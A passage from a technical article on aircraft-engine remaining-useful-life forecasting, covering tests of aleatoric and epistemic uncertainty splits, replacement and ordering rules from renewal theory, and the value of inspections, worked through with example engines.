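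This is what a true split would show, but it is limited evidence about RUL. The data cover four days of one transformer, and the network predicted temperature, not a failure date. Its only inputs are position and time, and it is trained to reproduce the temperature readings, so the added noise went directly into its training targets. In an RUL network the sensor readings are inputs, and noise in them affects the forecast less directly. The epistemic estimate was also small, at 0.001 to 0.016 compared with 0.10 to 1.4 for the aleatoric one. An estimate that is always near zero will look stable under added noise whether or not it measures epistemic uncertainty.

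de Jong and colleagues avoided noisy inputs because it isn't clear whether they make the answer more random or only harder to learn. A network might need more examples to recognise compressor wear through noisy sensors, which would be a real increase in epistemic uncertainty. They changed the labels instead. For engines, this would mean moving each training engine's failure date by a random number of flights. The engineer should move all of an engine's labels by the same amount, because otherwise the network could average out the noise over neighbouring windows. Random shifts with a standard deviation of 6 flights should add 36 to the aleatoric variance.

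de Jong and colleagues tested this with image classifiers, shuffling the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training photographs. They split the uncertainty in two ways. When they used the variance of the network's outputs, much as the law of total variance does, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates both rose with the noise. When they used entropy, the epistemic estimate stayed fairly steady. RUL networks mostly use variance, so the first result is a warning. But a classifier's outputs pass through a further function that turns them into probabilities, and the leak may be smaller in a network that predicts a lifetime directly.

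### Removing engines

de Jong and colleagues also trained the classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the photographs. The aleatoric estimates should have stayed constant, but on a standard set of small photographs they rose as the data grew. A network can memorise a small data set and become too confident, which may explain the result. Variance collapse could do the same to an RUL network. Suppose that removing half of the engines doubles engine A's epistemic variance from 16 to 32, but memorisation cuts the aleatoric variance from 36.4 to 20.4. The total is still 52.4, so the planner sees the same interval although the forecast now rests on half as many failures.

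Della Libera's 2019 experiment with smaller training sets could not detect this problem, because he had set the aleatoric variance to zero.

de Jong and colleagues combine the two experiments into one score, the uncertainty disentanglement error:

¼ [ |*r*(a, noise) − 1| + |*r*(e, size) − 1| + |*r*(a, size)| + |*r*(e, noise)| ].

Here *r*(a, noise) is the correlation between the aleatoric estimate and the network's error rate as the labels become noisier, and *r*(e, size) is the correlation between the epistemic estimate and the error rate as the data set changes size. The last two terms measure how strongly each estimate responds to the wrong cause. A perfect split scores 0. A program that reported the total uncertainty as both estimates would have four correlations near 1 and score about 0.5. Averaged over four data sets, the variance-based splits scored between 0.51 and 0.73, which is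 no better than not splitting. The entropy-based splits scored between 0.36 and 0.46.

The average can hide a complete failure in one of the estimates. An ensemble trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, scored 0.25. Its epistemic estimate hardly responded to label noise (correlation 0.015), but its aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.95 with the effect of data size. The score also doesn't distinguish small changes from large ones. The correct rise from 12 to 24 in the example of the 33 engines would count as a serious leak, so an engineer working on RUL should also look at the changes in flights squared.

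The tests are practical for a small network. De Jong and colleagues found that four noise levels and four data sizes gave nearly the same score as ten of each. The unaltered data set serves as one level of both, so there are seven versions to train on. Training an ensemble of five networks on each version would take about 49 hours in sequence, at the 1.4 hours per network that Basora and colleagues needed. However, the score is based on averages over a whole data set, while a planner decides about one engine at a time. De Jong and colleagues warn that a good average doesn't guarantee a correct split for each case.

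### Leaving out a failure mode

The Scania ensemble comes closest to this test on engines. Its epistemic estimate hardly rose on FD003, which contains fan faults as well as the compressor wear the ensemble was trained on. When Srinivasan and colleagues plotted the sensor data in two dimensions, most of FD003 lay in the same region as FD001, and they took this as support for trusting the FD003 forecasts. The overlap could equally mean that the fan fault shifts the readings too little for the ensemble to detect. The comparison also pools all the FD003 engines, including those with familiar compressor wear, so the average could hide a rise on the fan-fault engines.

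A better test would leave one fault out of training and report the result only for engines that have it. *Uncertainty-aware Remaining Useful Life predictor* (2021) describes nine N-CMAPSS engines that would suit this. Some of the six training engines have a fault in the high-pressure turbine alone, and the others have a more complex fault that also affects the low-pressure turbine. All three test engines have the complex fault. An engineer could train only on engines with the simple fault and see whether the epistemic estimate rises on the test engines. Unit 14 flew very different routes from the training engines, so a rise on the other two test engines, units 11 and 15, would be clearer evidence that the unfamiliar fault caused it. Very few engines would remain for training, so this could only be a first check.

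An experiment with wine shows why this kind of test can mislead. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) trained 17 methods on chemical measurements of white wines and checked whether the epistemic estimate was higher for red ones. They scored each method by the chance that it would rank a random red wine above a random white one, so guessing scores 0.5. Most red wines are chemically far from white ones, and a deep ensemble scored 0.97. When they compared only red and white wines equally far from the training data, the ensemble's score fell to 0.67, and two methods based on Gaussian processes fell from 0.98 to about 0.54. A classifier trained on both colours still scored 0.95, so the measurements did contain enough information to tell them apart.

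A new flight route resembles the first comparison, because altitude and speed move outside their usual range. A new fault may resemble the second, with each sensor reading in its normal range but the combination unfamiliar. An engineer who tests only on new routes could conclude that the epistemic estimate works and then miss the fan fault. In Basora and colleagues' benchmark, the estimated uncertainty was slightly lower for engines with unfamiliar wear than for the others, which suggests that this risk is real.

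The aleatoric estimate is no more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. de Jong and colleagues left one class at a time out of the training data, then tested how well each estimate detected the missing class. The aleatoric estimate should not have helped, but with deep ensembles and the entropy split it scored 0.743 on average, against 0.741 for the epistemic estimate. In the Scania study, by contrast, the aleatoric estimate stayed the same on every subset. In neither study does it measure the real scatter in lifetimes under an unfamiliar fault, because the training data contain nothing to learn it from.

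de Jong and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in the network's hidden layers, which can map unfamiliar inputs onto the same internal values as familiar ones. If a network represents a failing fan exactly as it represents a worn compressor, nothing computed from those values can separate them. Wizgall and colleagues tried spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its inputs. For methods that read the epistemic estimate from a single network, it raised the rank correlation with the true value by about 0.1. It made no difference to ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout.

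### Changing settings that add no information

An estimate that depends on an arbitrary setting reflects that setting, at least in part. The simplest check is to retrain on the same data with new random starting weights. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, the aleatoric estimate should stay the same apart from numerical error.

Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou (2024), in *Uncertainty in Aircraft Turbofan Engine Prognostics on the C-MAPSS Dataset*, changed the dropout rate in a recurrent network that used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty. They trained the network on 80 FD001 engines and tested it on 20 others. They measured spread by adding up the width of the 95% interval over an engine's life, giving more weight to later flights.

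| Dropout rate | Typical error (flights) | Weighted interval spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 150,188 |
| 0.6 | 1.57 | 247,935 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 645,949 |

The data were the same each time, but the spread grew 4.3-fold. The error grew 1.4-fold, so a worse network can explain only a small part of the increase.

Simple arithmetic explains most of this widening. If a forecast is the sum of many units, and the software scales up the remaining units to make up for those it switches off, the standard deviation of the forecast is proportional to √(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the dropout rate. Raising *p* from 0.3 to 0.6 should then multiply the standard deviation by 1.9, and raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 should multiply it by 4.6. The measured factors are 1.7 and 4.3. The width of the interval therefore depends mainly on the chosen dropout rate, not on the failure records.

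The errors in this study are too small to be realistic, since other networks typically miss by 12 to 15 flights on FD001. The likely cause is that Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou gave the network each engine's complete history, extended to 362 flights by repeating the last reading. The network could probably detect where the repetition began, and therefore when the engine failed. This makes the accuracy figures unusable, but it doesn't explain why the spread follows the dropout rate.

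The estimates also depend on the method. Ramirez and colleagues trained a dropout version of their physics-informed network on the same transformer data, and its epistemic estimate ranged from 0.2 to 1.8, more than 100 times the Bayesian network's. The dropout version was less accurate, with a typical error of 1.90 degrees compared with 1.09, but that difference is far too small to justify a hundredfold gap in the epistemic estimates. They also varied the number of points at which training enforces the heat equation, a change that adds no measurements. They believe that too few points raised the epistemic estimate, while too many lowered it and inflated the aleatoric estimate.

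Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori found that Flipout, a form of variational inference, gave zero epistemic uncertainty for every face photograph they examined. They attribute this to the way Flipout reduces noise during training. A simpler explanation may be that they had disabled the prior, and without a prior nothing in the training objective keeps the weight distributions wide. De Jong and colleagues used Flipout with a prior and only in the last layers, and with the entropy split it had the best average score of the methods they tested. Flipout's performance can therefore depend heavily on how an engineer sets it up.

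de Jong and colleagues suggest choosing the dropout rate that gives the lowest disentanglement error. For one image classifier this was 0.6, though accuracy began to fall above 0.5. This is better than accepting a default, but the best rate will differ between networks and data sets. An engineer who tunes the rate on the noise and data-size tests needs other data to check the result.

### Estimates that rise and fall together

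Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, used a simpler test for failure, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates. It was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods whose uncertainty they could split in this way on ImageNet, and they concluded that both estimates were measuring much the same thing.

de Jong and colleagues object that the two true uncertainties may themselves be correlated, in which case good estimates must be correlated too. In the degradation model for engine A, for example, both parts shrink together as failure approaches, although the model separates them exactly. Mucsányi and colleagues had considered this point for their photographs, since ambiguous images are also rarer. They estimated that it could explain a correlation of at most 0.45.

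To check the correlation between the two estimates, Wizgall and colleagues took the inputs from 13 real data sets and generated the outputs from random functions with known noise, so they could calculate the true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties. The true uncertainties had an average rank correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for estimates from deep ensembles and 0.50 for those from Monte Carlo dropout. By this measure, the excess correlation in the estimates was smaller than earlier work had suggested. The excess grew when they counted the error of the network's own prediction as epistemic, because most methods measure only the spread of plausible answers and miss a bias that all the answers share.

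A realistic correlation doesn't mean the estimates are accurate. Across the 17 methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. These are the most relevant general results for RUL because the tasks involve predicting numbers, but the data are ordinary tables rather than long sensor histories from a few dozen machines.

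Two other recent results point in opposite directions. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of predictive uncertainty, describes an experiment that swapped up to half of the cat and dog labels in a set of photographs. The aleatoric estimate rose, but the link between the two estimates stayed almost the same at every noise level, which suggests that it comes from the model and not from the noise. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025), a study of object tracking in video, found a correlation of only 0.048 between the two estimates over 21,324 detections. The low correlation shows that the method does not report the total uncertainty twice, but two meaningless estimates would also be uncorrelated.

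Mucsányi and colleagues propose using a separate method for each kind of uncertainty instead of splitting one total. They paired an ordinary classifier's output with a measure of how far an image lies from the training data, and the correlation between the two fell to 0.15. An RUL system could combine a variance output with a distance measure in the same way. But their distance measure was tuned on the kind of image corruption used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption became stronger. A measure tuned to detect one engine fault might likewise miss another.

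### Objections to the two-way split

Some researchers doubt that there is a true split to test for. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) uses the example of a fair die, whose roll is a textbook case of randomness even though someone who knew its starting position and every rotation could predict the result. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the same point with a coin and concludes that the distinction is clear only within a chosen model.

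The choice of sensors has the same effect in maintenance. Suppose a new vibration sensor explains 20 of the 36.4 units of aleatoric variance for engine A. A network with the old sensors could not reduce those 20 units, but an engineer could remove them by installing the new sensor. De Jong and colleagues add that people often have information the model lacks. A mechanic who looks inside the engine may narrow a forecast even if the network labels nearly all of its uncertainty aleatoric.

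The border also depends on which data the engineer expects to gain. In the degradation model, engine A's drift is uncertain at first because drifts vary between engines. More failure records would not remove that variation, so it would be aleatoric for a network trained on thousands of engines. But engine A's own readings gradually reveal its drift, so the uncertainty is epistemic in the degradation model. Both labels are right, because the first concerns data from more engines and the second concerns more readings from engine A. The objection is therefore a reason to state which sensors, model and new data the split assumes. Once these are fixed, removing engines from the training data is a fair test of whether more engines would help.

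Sankararaman and Goebel (2013), in *Why is the Remaining Useful Life Prediction Uncertain?*, went further and argued that the two-way split does not suit prognostics at all. Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou agree. They say that "epistemic" covers such different things, including the machine's present condition and its future loads, that the label doesn't show an engineer what to do. They favour a scheme of five sources, four from Sankararaman in 2015 and one, past uncertainty, that Eleftheroglou added in 2020:

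- Past uncertainty comes from manufacturing, assembly and the quality of the materials.
- Present uncertainty concerns the machine's true condition now.
- Future uncertainty concerns the loads and environment still to come.
- Model uncertainty comes from the model's parameters and biases.
- Prediction-method uncertainty comes from the formula that converts the model's state into a remaining life.

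Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou give an example of the last source. They changed the formula in a hidden Markov model to account for the time already spent in the current stage of wear. With the same data, the interval spread fell by about 11% and the typical error from 45.0 to 43.1 flights.

The five sources match an engineer's choices more closely than the two-way split does. Checking engine A's condition and asking the airline for its flight schedule are different actions, and the five-source scheme treats them separately. But Salinas-Camus and Eleftheroglou knew of no application of the scheme to a real machine. They also see no practical way to use it with deep networks, because the weights have no physical meaning. For these networks, the last two sources merge into one. They accept that each source can still include uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. An engineer could use both schemes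 by asking how much of the uncertainty from each of the five sources new information would remove.

### The same names for different quantities

Even researchers who accept the two-way split use it for different quantities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that machine learning has more concepts of uncertainty than two categories can hold. The object-tracking study, for example, treats the limits of a network's design as epistemic, so its epistemic estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.24 as the network became larger.

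Thil, Read and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator*, used the terms differently again on C-MAPSS. Their variational autoencoder compresses sensor readings into a probability distribution and then reconstructs them. They sample from this distribution to obtain the aleatoric part and switch off units in the reconstructing half of the network to obtain the epistemic part. Both describe the error in the reconstructed sensor readings, not the scatter in failure dates. A separate model uses them, along with other signs of wear, to predict a single RUL.

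Thil and colleagues credit their improved predictions to separating the two parts of the uncertainty, but the improvement more likely came from combining several signs of wear. Their variational autoencoder was no more accurate than a plain autoencoder, which cannot separate the two parts. A planner also can't use either part to set a safety margin measured in flights. To run the four tests on such a system, an engineer would first have to make its final model output a distribution of lifetimes and then split that distribution's variance.

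## Choosing when to replace a part

A planner with a forecast for engine A still has to choose a date to take it out of service. A preventive replacement happens on a planned date before the engine fails, while a corrective replacement follows a failure and usually costs more. The best date depends on the cost of each kind of replacement and the probability that the engine fails by each date.

### A choice between two dates

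Suppose the hangar can take engine A after 20 more flights or after 30. Each flight the engine completes is worth 5 to the airline, and a failure costs 900 more than a planned replacement. The combined forecast of the five networks has a mean of 40 flights and a total variance of 52.4, or a standard deviation of 7.2. If the forecast is treated as normal, the comparison has three steps:

1. The probability of failure is 0.3% within 20 flights and 8.4% within 30, so waiting adds 8.1 percentage points.
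2. The added failures cost 0.081 × 900, or about 73.
3. The ten extra flights are worth 10 × 5 = 50.

Waiting costs more than it saves, so the planner should replace the engine after 20 flights. If the planner leaves out epistemic uncertainty, the standard deviation falls to 6.0 flights and the added failure cost appears to be only 43. The planner then wrongly waits for the later slot, which costs the airline about 23 on average.

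Engine B has the same mean and total variance as engine A, so its best date is the same. For both engines, leaving out either part of the variance reverses the decision:

| Variance in the forecast | Added failure cost, engine A | Added failure cost, engine B | Date chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 73 | 73 | 20 flights |
| Aleatoric only | 43 | 6 | 30 flights |
| Epistemic only | 6 | 43 | 30 flights |

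The planner needs only the total distribution to choose when to replace an engine, because the cost depends on when the engine fails, not on the source of the uncertainty. If the five networks are equally plausible, the probability of failure within 30 flights is the average of their five probabilities. For engine A, those probabilities range from 0.4% to 25%. With the five separate curves instead of one normal curve, the added failure cost is 75 for engine A and 81 for engine B, and the planner still replaces both at 20 flights. The split between aleatoric and epistemic variance matters when the planner has another option, such as inspecting the engine first.

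However, the total has to be accurate. The two dates cost the same if the standard deviation is 6.3 flights, so a forecast for engine A that is 13% too narrow is enough to change the decision. If the hangar were always available, the best date would be about 24 flights away, when the risk of failure on the next flight reaches 5/900, or 0.56%.

### The long-run cost per flight

An airline replaces engines over and over, so it wants the lowest cost over many engines. Renewal theory, the mathematics of processes that repeatedly start afresh, gives a simple formula for this. A cycle runs from the installation of one engine to its replacement, and

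long-run cost per flight = expected cost of one cycle / expected length of one cycle.

Suppose the airline replaces every engine at age *T* unless it fails first. The cost per flight is then

[*c*<sub>p</sub>(1 − *F*(*T*)) + *c*<sub>c</sub>*F*(*T*)] / ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> (1 − *F*(*t*)) d*t*,

where *c*<sub>p</sub> is the cost of a preventive replacement, *c*<sub>c</sub> is the cost of a corrective one, and *F*(*t*) is the probability that a new engine fails by age *t*. The integral is the average number of flights an engine completes before the airline replaces it.

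For a fleet whose lifetimes are normal with a mean of 200 flights and a standard deviation of 20, with costs of 800 for a preventive replacement and 1,700 for a corrective one, the results are:

| Replacement age | Engines that fail first | Average flights completed | Cost per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.6% | 150.0 | 5.37 |
| 167 | 4.9% | 166.6 | 5.07 |
| 180 | 15.9% | 178.3 | 5.29 |
| Only after failure | 100% | 200.0 | 8.50 |

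The best fixed age is about 167 flights. A planner who knew every failure date in advance would pay 800/200 = 4.00 per flight, so a good planner with imperfect forecasts should pay between 4.00 and 5.07. Each extra flight by engine A is therefore worth about 5, because it postpones the next engine and all later ones by one flight, and those engines cost about 5 per flight.

The formula divides average cost by average lifetime. Kamariotis, Tatsis and colleagues (2023), in *A metric for assessing and optimizing data-driven prognostic algorithms for predictive maintenance*, point out that some researchers instead calculate each engine's cost per flight and average the results, which can be a poor approximation if lifetimes vary a lot. For example, if the airline spends 800 on each of two engines, and one flies 100 flights and the other 300, their costs per flight are 8 and 2.67, which average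 5.33. But the airline paid 1,600 for 400 flights, or 4 per flight.

### Why the rate must come from the whole fleet

A more common mistake is to put one engine's forecast into the formula. Mitici and colleagues, for example, divided the expected cost of replacing an engine by the flights it had already made plus those it was expected to make, and chose the replacement date with the lowest ratio. Kamariotis and colleagues explain that this treats one engine's forecast as the lifetime distribution of the whole population.

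Suppose an engine in the example fleet has already flown 200 flights and its forecast is 40 more, with a standard deviation of 6.0. With this engine's own forecast, the formula gives 3.64 per flight for replacement after 20 more flights and 3.67 after 30, so the planner chooses the earlier date. But the next engine will probably last about 200 flights, not 240, and the fleet costs about 5 per flight. Ten more flights are therefore worth about 50, which is more than the added failure cost of 43, so the planner should wait. For an engine with an unusually short life, the formula overvalues each extra flight, and the planner may wait too long.

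To correct this, Kamariotis and colleagues chose the date *s* that minimises

*c*<sub>c</sub>*F*(*s*) + *c*<sub>p</sub>(1 − *F*(*s*)) + *g* × (expected flights lost by replacing at *s*).

Here *F* is the forecast for this engine and *g* is the long-run cost per flight for the fleet. For engine A, with *g* = 5, the total is 903 for replacement after 20 flights and 927 after 30. In a test on 2,000 simulated components with fairly uncertain forecasts, the corrected method replaced components somewhat later than the single-engine formula and came closer to the lowest possible cost.

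### Replacing now or at the next opportunity

Airlines can usually replace an engine only at certain times, and at each opportunity the planner must decide whether to replace it or wait. A common rule is to replace the engine if the probability of failure before the next opportunity exceeds *c*<sub>p</sub>/*c*<sub>c</sub>, which in the example is 800/1,700, or 47%. If engine A's forecast stays the same and opportunities come every ten flights, the probability of failure before the next one is 8% after 20 flights and 45% after 30. Both are below the threshold, so the planner would wait until 40 flights, by which time half of such engines would have failed.

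The threshold is too high because it comes from comparing the whole cost of a planned replacement with the risk of failure. The airline will have to pay for a replacement soon anyway, so waiting saves only the value of a few more flights. In the simulation by Kamariotis and colleagues, the best threshold was below *c*<sub>p</sub>/*c*<sub>c</sub> at every cost ratio.

Koutas and Straub (2026), in *Leaf It to Renewal*, a preprint from 2025 that they revised in December 2026, derived a better rule by comparing just two plans:

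- If the planner replaces the engine now, the airline pays *c*<sub>p</sub> and then the fleet's usual cost *g* for every later flight.
- If the planner intends to replace it at the next opportunity, Δ flights away, the engine fails first with probability *p*. The airline then pays *c*<sub>c</sub>, and the usual cost starts at the failure. Otherwise it pays *c*<sub>p</sub> after Δ flights, and the usual cost starts then.

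After the terms common to both plans cancel, the planner should replace the engine now if

*g*Δ < *p*[*c*<sub>c</sub> − *c*<sub>p</sub> + *g*(Δ − *m*)],

where *m* is the average number of flights to failure among engines that fail before the next opportunity. The left side is the value of the flights gained by waiting, and the right side is the expected loss from a failure, including the flights that the failure cuts off.

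For engine A, *g*Δ is 50. After 10 flights, *p* is about 0.3% and the right side is about 3, which is less than 50, so the planner waits. After 20 flights, *p* is 8.1% and *m* is about 7, so the right side is 0.081 × (900 + 15) = 74, which is more than 50, and the planner replaces the engine. In practice, the planner would use a new forecast for each decision.

The true value of *g* depends on the rule, so the planner must start with an estimate. Koutas and Straub used the cost of the best fixed replacement age in their main tests, which is 5.07 in the example. They found that *c*<sub>p</sub> divided by the average lifetime, which is 4.00 in the example, worked almost as well. The planner would replace engine A if its failure probability were above about 5.5% with the higher estimate, or 4.4% with the lower one. Its failure probability is 8.1%, above both thresholds, so a rough estimate is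 good enough here.

Koutas and Straub acknowledge that the rule tends to schedule replacements too early. It compares replacing a part now only with replacing it at the next opportunity, which leaves out the value of being able to check a new forecast then and wait again.

### Tuning a rule on few failures

An engineer can derive a replacement rule from theory, or test many thresholds on past run-to-failure records and keep the one with the lowest cost. Koutas and Straub compared the two approaches by simulating lifetimes and forecasts directly, without sensors or a neural network. The lifetimes had a mean of 225 flights and a standard deviation of 40, and the forecasts were calibrated by design. With a million simulated failures available for tuning, a tuned threshold and a version of their rule with a tuned *g* performed equally well, and their untuned rule was only slightly worse.

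Few operators have data on more than a few dozen failures, so Koutas and Straub repeated the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 failures. They assumed that a corrective replacement costs ten times as much as a preventive one, ran each case 20 times and checked the results on a million new lifetimes. With few failures, the tuned rules were sometimes much worse than the untuned ones. Koutas and Straub's own untuned rule gave good results even with only ten failures.

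With ten failures, a wide range of thresholds leads to the same replacements and so the same cost, which means we can't tell from the data which threshold is best. The untuned rule uses the failures only to estimate *g*, a much easier task. In the example fleet, the average of ten lifetimes has a standard error of about 6 flights, so an estimate of *c*<sub>p</sub> divided by the average lifetime would typically be off by only 3%.

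A small change in a tuned threshold can raise costs sharply. Kamariotis and colleagues tuned one on 80 C-MAPSS engines, assuming that a failure costs 100 times as much as a planned replacement, and found that 0.85 was best. At 0.9, two of the 80 engines failed before replacement, and those two failures alone would raise the average cost per engine about 3.5-fold.

The advantage of tuning is that it can correct a biased forecast. The threshold of 0.85 was so high because the network overstated the probability of failure. The untuned rule doesn't correct for such bias. If the forecast for engine A leaves out the epistemic part, *p* is 4.8% instead of 8.1%. This is below the 5.5% needed when *g* is 5, so the planner makes the same mistake as before. An engineer should therefore check the forecast's calibration on held-back engines before using the untuned rule.

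### Scoring a forecast by its cost

The usual scores for forecasts, such as the root-mean-square error, don't measure how much money a forecast saves. Kamariotis and colleagues proposed a score that does:

*M* = (*R* − *R*<sub>perfect</sub>) / *R*<sub>perfect</sub>.

*R* is the long-run cost per flight with a given network and replacement rule, and *R*<sub>perfect</sub> is the cost if the planner replaced every engine at the last opportunity before it failed. A score of 0 is the best possible. Ignoring the limits on when engines can be replaced, replacing them at the best fixed age in the example fleet gives a score of (5.07 − 4.00)/4.00, or 27%. A network is worth using for maintenance only if it scores lower than that.

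This score depends mainly on how good the forecasts are late in an engine's life, when the planner has to decide. It can also be used to compare a network that predicts a full distribution with one that predicts only the probability of failure in the next ten flights. The result depends on the costs and the replacement rule, so the network that scores best for one airline may not do so for another.

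Kamariotis and colleagues trained four models on 80 FD001 engines and tested them on 20 others, with replacement opportunities every ten flights. A recurrent network did best. When a failure cost ten times as much as a planned replacement, its score (lower is better) was 1.6% with the simple threshold rule and 4.8% with their corrected method. No engine failed under either rule, and the difference came from 13 engines that the corrected method replaced ten flights earlier. They warn that 20 engines are too few for a reliable score. A single failure would have added about 45 percentage points.

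### Savings in simulated fleets

Most of the evidence that probabilistic forecasts lower maintenance costs comes from simulations. The engine data usually come from C-MAPSS, and the researchers choose the costs and the hangar schedule. The percentages below compare planning methods under those assumptions and don't estimate what an airline would save.

In one of the most complete tests, Mitici and colleagues trained a convolutional network with Monte Carlo dropout on 568 C-MAPSS engines and used 141 others for planning. Their simulated airline had 50 engines, each flying once a day for ten years. Each engine had a maintenance slot every 10 to 20 days, and the hangar could take one planned replacement a day. A planned replacement cost 10, an extra slot outside the schedule cost another 10, and a failure cost 50. Every ten days, an optimisation program used the latest forecasts to choose replacement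 dates.

Over 10,000 simulated runs, this approach cost 53% less than time-based maintenance, which uses only an engine's age and the lifetimes of past engines. The airline made 32% fewer replacements, and the average number of failures in ten years fell from 62 to 0.003. Perfect knowledge of the failure dates would have cut costs by a further 14%. The time-based planner used a single list of lifetimes from all four C-MAPSS subsets, which differ in faults and flight conditions. Those lifetimes probably vary more than they would in one airline's fleet, which would make the baseline easier to beat.

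The best replacement date for a single engine was usually near the lower end of its 99% interval. For example, it was 83 flights away for an engine with an interval of 83 to 144 flights. For engine A, the lower end is 21 flights and the best date is 24 flights away. This pattern depends on the costs, and the best date would be later if failures cost less.

Mitici and colleagues used only the spread between 1,000 dropout passes as their distribution, with no noise term. In theory this spread is the epistemic part alone, which for engine A would put the added failure cost of waiting at 6 instead of 73. Their method worked because the spread happened to be nearly as wide as the total error. On the engines used for planning, the 90% intervals contained between 82% and 90% of the true lifetimes, depending on the subset. The spread depends heavily on the dropout rate, which they set to 0.5, so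 another network's spread might not match its total error as closely.

Frequent forecast updates also prevented failures. For one engine with 55 flights left, the network predicted 93 and put the probability of failure within 55 flights at zero, so the best replacement date based on its forecast was ten flights after the engine would have failed. By about 40 flights before failure, the forecast had improved enough that the best date was again early enough. An airline that must schedule replacements months ahead would benefit less from these updates.

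Lee and Mitici (2022), in *Deep reinforcement learning for predictive aircraft maintenance using probabilistic Remaining-Useful-Life prognostics*, let a program learn the replacement rule by trial and error. Every 30 flights, the program received the estimated probability of failure within each of the next 30 flights, and either chose a replacement date or did nothing. A failure cost 2. A planned replacement cost 1, less 0.01 for each flight of notice. The results are averages over 3,000 flights:

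| Strategy | Total cost | Failures | Replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rule | 17.8 | 0.6 | 14.9 |
| Replace at the mean estimate | 25.2 | 10.9 | 14.0 |
| Replace only after failure | 28.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Perfect knowledge | 16.1 | 0 | 14.0 |

The learned rule cost 29.3% less than replacing engines at the mean estimate, and 11% more than replacing them with perfect knowledge of when they would fail. But the mean estimate is a poor replacement date, because half of the engines would fail before it even if the forecast were accurate and symmetric. In this test, 78% did. Lee and Mitici did not test a simple rule that uses the whole distribution, so it isn't clear how much of the saving needs reinforcement learning. They also trained and evaluated the learned rule on the same 130 engines, which may overstate how well it would work on new ones.

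One fixed threshold may not suit every engine. The program replaced three engines when their estimated probabilities of failure were 11%, 7% and 1%. A fixed threshold of 11% would have missed the failures of the second and third engines, while a threshold of 1% would have replaced the first two much earlier than necessary. These are three selected cases, though. A rule learned by a network is also hard for an engineer to check.

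### Ordering spare parts

A planned replacement is possible only if the new part has arrived. In *A prognostic driven predictive maintenance framework based on Bayesian deep learning*, Zhuang, Xu and Wang (2023) therefore choose the ordering date and the replacement date together. Their recurrent network estimates epistemic uncertainty with dropout, and a small second network estimates aleatoric uncertainty as a noise variance, so the forecast includes both.

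The planner first finds a tentative replacement date that falls within an available maintenance window. The ordering date is the average of the most recent tentative dates minus the delivery time. For example, if the last three tentative dates for engine A were flights 226, 221 and 219 of its life, and delivery takes 12 flights, the average is 222 and the planner orders the part at flight 210. Averaging stops the order date from jumping with every forecast, but it also delays the response to a new fault. If the tentative dates are 222, 222 and then 205, the planner orders the part at flight 204, and it arrives 11 flights after the latest tentative date.

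Zhuang and colleagues' replacement rule has two weaknesses. It averages the individual ratios of cost to lifetime instead of dividing the average cost by the average lifetime. It also counts the cost of a planned replacement if the planner replaces the part now, but not if the planner waits, although the airline will still need a replacement later. The rule therefore works much like the threshold *c*<sub>p</sub>/*c*<sub>c</sub>, which is usually too high.

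Koutas and Straub applied their method to ordering parts, where an early order incurs storage costs and a late one leaves the machine idle. In their simulation, the untuned rule beat the untuned threshold at most cost ratios, and by much larger margins than for replacement. But tuning also helped more. A threshold tuned on 100 failures usually beat the untuned rule, and one tuned on only ten had a better median result than the rule.

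Koutas and Straub also tested ordering on real sensor-based forecasts for the 100 simulated engines in FD001, using 100 random splits of 80 engines for training and 20 for testing. The untuned rule was the best or close to the best at all four cost ratios, and the tuned rules varied more from split to split. They did not test replacement on these engines because the network's forecasts were good enough to make almost any rule nearly perfect. They suspect that the tuned rules did worse partly because the same 80 engines were used both to train the network and to tune the rules. An engineer should therefore tune a rule on engines that were not used to train the network.

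## Deciding when to inspect, collect data or defer to an engineer

Engines A and B have the same best replacement date, but they need different treatment when the planner can pay for more information before choosing a date. An inspection may remove the epistemic part of the variance, which is larger for engine B.

### What an inspection is worth

Suppose mechanics can inspect either engine before the hangar slot at 20 flights, for example with a borescope, a small camera that they feed into the engine to look at the blades. Suppose also that the inspection removes all of the epistemic variance and none of the aleatoric variance. Without an inspection, the planner replaces both engines at 20 flights, because waiting until 30 gains flights worth 50 but adds 73 in expected failure costs. The inspection is worth the average amount that the planner saves by being able to change that choice, which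 takes four steps to calculate:

1. The inspection will shift the mean forecast from 40 flights to a new value. The planner doesn't know that value yet, but it follows a normal distribution around 40. Its variance is the epistemic variance, so its standard deviation is 4 flights for engine A and 6 for engine B.
2. After the inspection only the aleatoric scatter remains, with a standard deviation of 6.0 flights for engine A and 4.0 for engine B. For each possible new mean, the planner calculates the added failure cost of waiting.
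3. If that cost is below 50, the planner waits and saves the difference. Otherwise the planner replaces the engine at 20 flights, as before, and saves nothing.
4. The value of the inspection is the average saving over all the possible new means.

Here are the results if the mean stays at 40 or moves by one standard deviation:

| Engine | New mean | Added failure cost of waiting | Gain from waiting |
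|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 140 | −90 |
| A | 40 | 43 | 7 |
| A | 44 | 9 | 41 |
| B | 34 | 145 | −95 |
| B | 40 | 6 | 44 |
| B | 46 | 0 | 50 |

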